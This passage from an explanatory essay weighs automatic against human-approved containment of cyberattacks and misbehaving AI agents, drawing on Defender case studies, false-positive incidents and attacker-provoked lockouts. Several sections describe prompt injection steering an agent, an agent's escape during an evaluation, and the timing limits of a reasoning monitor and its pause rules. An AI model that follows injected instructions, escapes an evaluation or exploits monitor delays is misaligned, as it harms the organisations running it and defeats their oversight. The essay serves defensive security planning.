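2. People usually take longer than that to assess an alert and approve a response.
3. Software can distinguish attacks from harmless activity accurately enough to act alone.
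4. A wrong stop costs little compared with the harm that a correct one prevents.
5. Therefore, software should contain suspected attacks without waiting for a person.

There is good evidence that some intruders spread through a network or steal data within minutes. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, measured an average of 29 minutes in 2025 between a criminal's first access and the move to another part of the victim's network. It calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds, and in another case data theft began within four minutes. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a finding by another vendor, Palo Alto Networks, that the fastest quarter of attacks in 2025 extracted data four times as quickly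 as a year earlier.

Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the drop doesn't show that attackers work proportionally faster. The pattern also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

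Other intruders move slowly. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time to detect an intrusion rose from 11 days to 14, and it was 122 days for espionage. Containing such an intruder two minutes after the alert rather than two hours makes little difference to what the intruder has already taken. Kutscher also did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures.

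People are often slow to respond. In a survey published in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (Greene, 2026), 68% of organisations detected attacks on their accounts and credentials within 24 hours, but only 55% contained them in that time. The 55% covers every containment time up to 24 hours, so it can't be compared directly with the 29-minute average. But the survey suggests that nearly half of organisations take more than a day, by which time a fast intruder would have finished.

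Approval may account for only a small part of the delay. Microsoft, which sells automated response, cites an estimate that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated because security teams lack capacity. In the refund theft described earlier, removing the manager's approval would save $80, whereas calling an analyst immediately would save nearly $2,900. Automatic containment avoids both delays, but so does an alert to a responder's phone if the responder answers.

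The premise about accuracy is the hardest to satisfy with an alert like the shop's, which is wrong more than 95% of the time. This may become harder as companies use more agents. In August, CrowdStrike found that AI agents' activity now gives its threat hunters 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity does, which makes it harder to tell attacks from expected work. Kutscher advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second group may already have its tools in place. A system that follows this advice automatically has to act on weak evidence, so its response must cause little disruption.

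### Results from products and research

Microsoft has published a timeline of an automatic containment at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Microsoft's security product, Defender, raised two alerts at 09:23:20. It selected isolation at 09:25:02 and finished isolating the computer at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts. The analysis took 102 of those seconds and the isolation command took 12. Microsoft reports that no further malicious activity followed and that the security team did not have to act during the response.

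The timing started with the alerts, however, and the user had opened the file sometime between 08:30 and 09:22. The attacker may therefore have had from about a minute to 53 minutes on the computer before Defender reacted. Microsoft also chose the example, so it can't show how often the product succeeds.

Microsoft says that Defender isolates a computer only when its verdict meets a threshold that the company keeps at 99% precision. At that precision, automatic stops would be worthwhile unless a false one did more than 99 times the harm that a correct one prevents. The figure is the vendor's own and doesn't measure how many attacks never reach the threshold. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so false stops may make up a larger share of all stops at a company that has few attacks than at Microsoft's average customer.

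In another of the company's case studies, the target was a large educational institution with more than 2,000 devices and 33 servers. The attacker already controlled an administrator account for the whole network and tried to spread ransomware through group policies, which are settings that Windows administrators send to many computers at once. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender acted before the attacker deployed the ransomware. It temporarily restricted the use of group policies, according to SOC Prime's *Case Study*, and prevented encryption on 97% of devices. If the figure is right, that is a very good result, though the protection was incomplete. Restricting group policies, which administrators use occasionally, is also far less disruptive than disconnecting 2,000 computers.

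Tests of similar ideas on agents have been less encouraging. In ProbGuard, halting a simulated household robot at the first sign of danger prevented most unsafe runs but also kept the robot from finishing most of its tasks. A company that measured only the attacks it stopped would consider such a system successful and overlook the unfinished tasks.

*AIR* (2026) builds the whole response into the agent's own loop. It checks for incidents as the agent works, contains them, repairs the effects and tries to prevent a recurrence. The agent can therefore use what it knows about the task when it undoes a mistake. But AIR depends on how well the agent reasons as well as on its rules, and badly configured rules could protect too little or restrict too much. Relying on the agent's reasoning seems reasonable when the agent has made an honest error. After an injection, however, the agent may still be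 following the attacker's instructions while it repairs the damage, so the shop would want separate software to revoke the agent's keys.

### False stops

Security software has caused large disruptions when there was no attack. In April 2010, a McAfee update mistook svchost.exe, a core Windows program, for malware and removed it from computers running Windows XP, many of which then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. In January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender made one of its rules delete harmless shortcuts from users' desktops, Start menus and taskbars. The programs still worked, but many users couldn't find them, and Microsoft had to publish a script to recreate the shortcuts.

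In 2022, a fault caused Microsoft Defender to flag part of Microsoft Office as ransomware, producing a wave of false alerts over about two hours (ITPro, *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers*). Administrators could ignore the alerts. If software had automatically isolated every computer with such an alert, the same fault could have disconnected much of a company within hours.

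These cases show a weakness in using average precision to justify automatic action. A detector could be right 99% of the time over a year and still make most of its mistakes on one day, because a bad update affects every computer at once. A hundred wrong stops are a nuisance when spread over a year but could close the business if they happen in the same hour. Capping automatic stops per hour would contain this damage. But a real attack can also hit a hundred computers in an hour, so the system should call a person immediately if it would otherwise exceed the cap.

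Even correct automatic containment can cause trouble if nobody recognises it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) studies how automatic responses disrupt organisations. In one of its cases, from spring 2025 and retold by CSO Online, an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender had disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts did not realise that their own software was responsible, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. A message naming the software, the original alert and the affected accounts would probably have prevented the escalation.

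### Attackers who provoke stops

Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could cause an outage without destroying anything, by triggering automatic containment. The test network had 18 accounts, and Enriquez imitated an intruder working by hand through several of them until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's account system.

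This was a small laboratory network, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same to a company with thousands of accounts. Defender's detection of an attack on the accounts was arguably correct. Each account may have met the threshold for disabling, but disabling the last administrator does much more harm than disabling the first, and Defender had no limit based on the combined effect of its actions.

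Microsoft declined to comment to CSO Online on the study, but advised customers to leave automatic disruption switched on. It said opting out materially increases risk, and administrators can adjust the level of automation and exclude particular users, devices or addresses. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, which published the study, considers such tools most important for understaffed security teams. These teams are also the least likely to have configured them, and Ullrich warned that attackers can exploit unconfigured tools to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay the response.

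Exempting every administrator account would have kept Enriquez's network running, but the attacker at the educational institution was using one. A better compromise would be to exempt only one emergency account that nobody uses for daily work and whose password is kept offline. Any login to it could raise an immediate alert, as with a decoy credential.

At the shop, anyone can trigger an alert by pasting a well-known injection into a ticket. If each alert pauses the whole agent, at a cost of $2,000, ten such tickets cost the shop up to $20,000. Pausing only the session that triggered the alert interrupts only the sender's own conversation. The cost rule treats the number of false alarms as fixed, so it doesn't account for an attacker who can trigger as many as they like. An automatic response should therefore affect as little as possible beyond what the person who triggered it controls.

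### Half-finished actions

Stopping an agent between two steps can leave records inconsistent. Suppose software pauses the support agent after it has refunded the kettle but before it has emailed the customer. If a new session later picks up the unanswered ticket, it may issue a second refund. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number based on the order, so the payment system rejects any repeat of the same refund.

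Containment is more difficult when the agent is deleting data. If the office assistant has deleted 2,300 of 5,000 records when its credentials stop working, the remaining records may refer to customers whose records are gone. Databases can avoid this by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But an agent's task often covers several systems, and a transaction cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

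AWS's snapshot of pending operations helps with this by showing responders what the agent was about to do. Its instruction to notify dependent workflows also matters, because a workflow waiting for the agent's answer may otherwise fail or keep repeating its request. If interrupting an action would be dangerous, software could let the agent finish the current step and block the next one, but that would be a mistake if the current step was the theft.

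### Making a wrong stop cheaper

A mistaken measure does less harm if it can be reversed. The shop can release a held refund with one click, but it can't restore an old password that it has replaced everywhere. Microsoft says that security teams can undo all of Defender's automatic disruption actions. It also says that it first runs new detectors in an audit mode, where they only record what they would have done. A stop is harder to undo if it has disabled the accounts of the people who would undo it, as could happen in a network like Enriquez's. Undoing a stop also doesn't bring back the customers who left while the agent was paused.

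Expiry limits the disruption when nobody reviews a stop. Defender's automatic isolation lifts after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, and operators can release a computer earlier. If the alert was correct, however, expiry gives the intruder another chance. A 12-hour isolation that starts on Friday evening ends on Saturday morning, possibly before anyone has investigated. Expiry therefore suits weak alerts and measures that cause little disruption. For a probable attack, the software should keep renewing the isolation and calling people until one of them makes a decision.

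Limiting what automatic containment can cut off protects against both bad updates and shutdowns provoked by an attacker, but containment then works only if the attack stays within the same limits. At QNET, isolating one computer was enough because the intruder had not moved to others. It would not have been enough at Hugging Face, where the agents could use stolen credentials from outside. Automatic isolation in Defender currently covers only employees' workstations, so a mistake can't disconnect a server that thousands of people use.

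Requiring human approval for severe measures protects against mistakes that would be expensive to reverse. It works best if software has already taken a milder step, such as a pause, which can keep the loss from growing while the manager considers a $20,000 credential reset. Without that step, waiting for approval during a real attack would cost the shop $50,000 an hour.

### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

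According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its reasoning monitor finds something concerning. For the most severe alerts, it calls responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on software that would terminate an evaluation if nobody responds within a short time.

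Under this rule a person still decides, but uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more waiting. In terms of the cost rule, requiring conclusive evidence of a false alarm amounts to setting a very low threshold for pausing. That makes sense if pausing an evaluation does little harm compared with an escape. If OpenAI required a pause whenever the probability of a real problem exceeded 1%, it would be treating an escape as at least 99 times as harmful as a false pause.

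The rule would probably have required a pause on 27 June if it had also covered network alerts, since the port sweep was not a false alarm. Someone could still wrongly dismiss an alert as false because the activity looks normal for a hacking test. The time limits also suit evaluations that run for days better than thefts that finish in minutes. If notification and assessment take 30 minutes each, an agent has an hour, about twice as long as the average intruder tracked by CrowdStrike needs to start spreading.

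OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying this matters most when the evidence is unclear, because responders who aren't sure they are allowed to stop an expensive project may well leave it running.

Governments have so far offered principles more than procedures. On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as these allies' first guidance specifically on AI agents. As quoted by TinyFish, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains." This supports reversible measures and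 limited permissions, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence of an attack should be before software disconnects a server, which depends on consequences that only the organisation knows.

Restarting needs stricter approval than stopping. AWS recommends that several people authorise an agent's return to service, while a single responder, or software alone, can quarantine it. A wrong stop usually does a known amount of harm for each hour it lasts, but a premature restart can allow the whole attack to happen again, as it did after OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. The extra approvals make false stops last longer, so the shop would want them before restoring a revoked database key, but not before resuming every paused conversation. AWS also recommends rehearsing containment every quarter. A rehearsal would show whether the software can find every copy of the agent, and whether two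 people with the authority to restart it can be reached on a Sunday.
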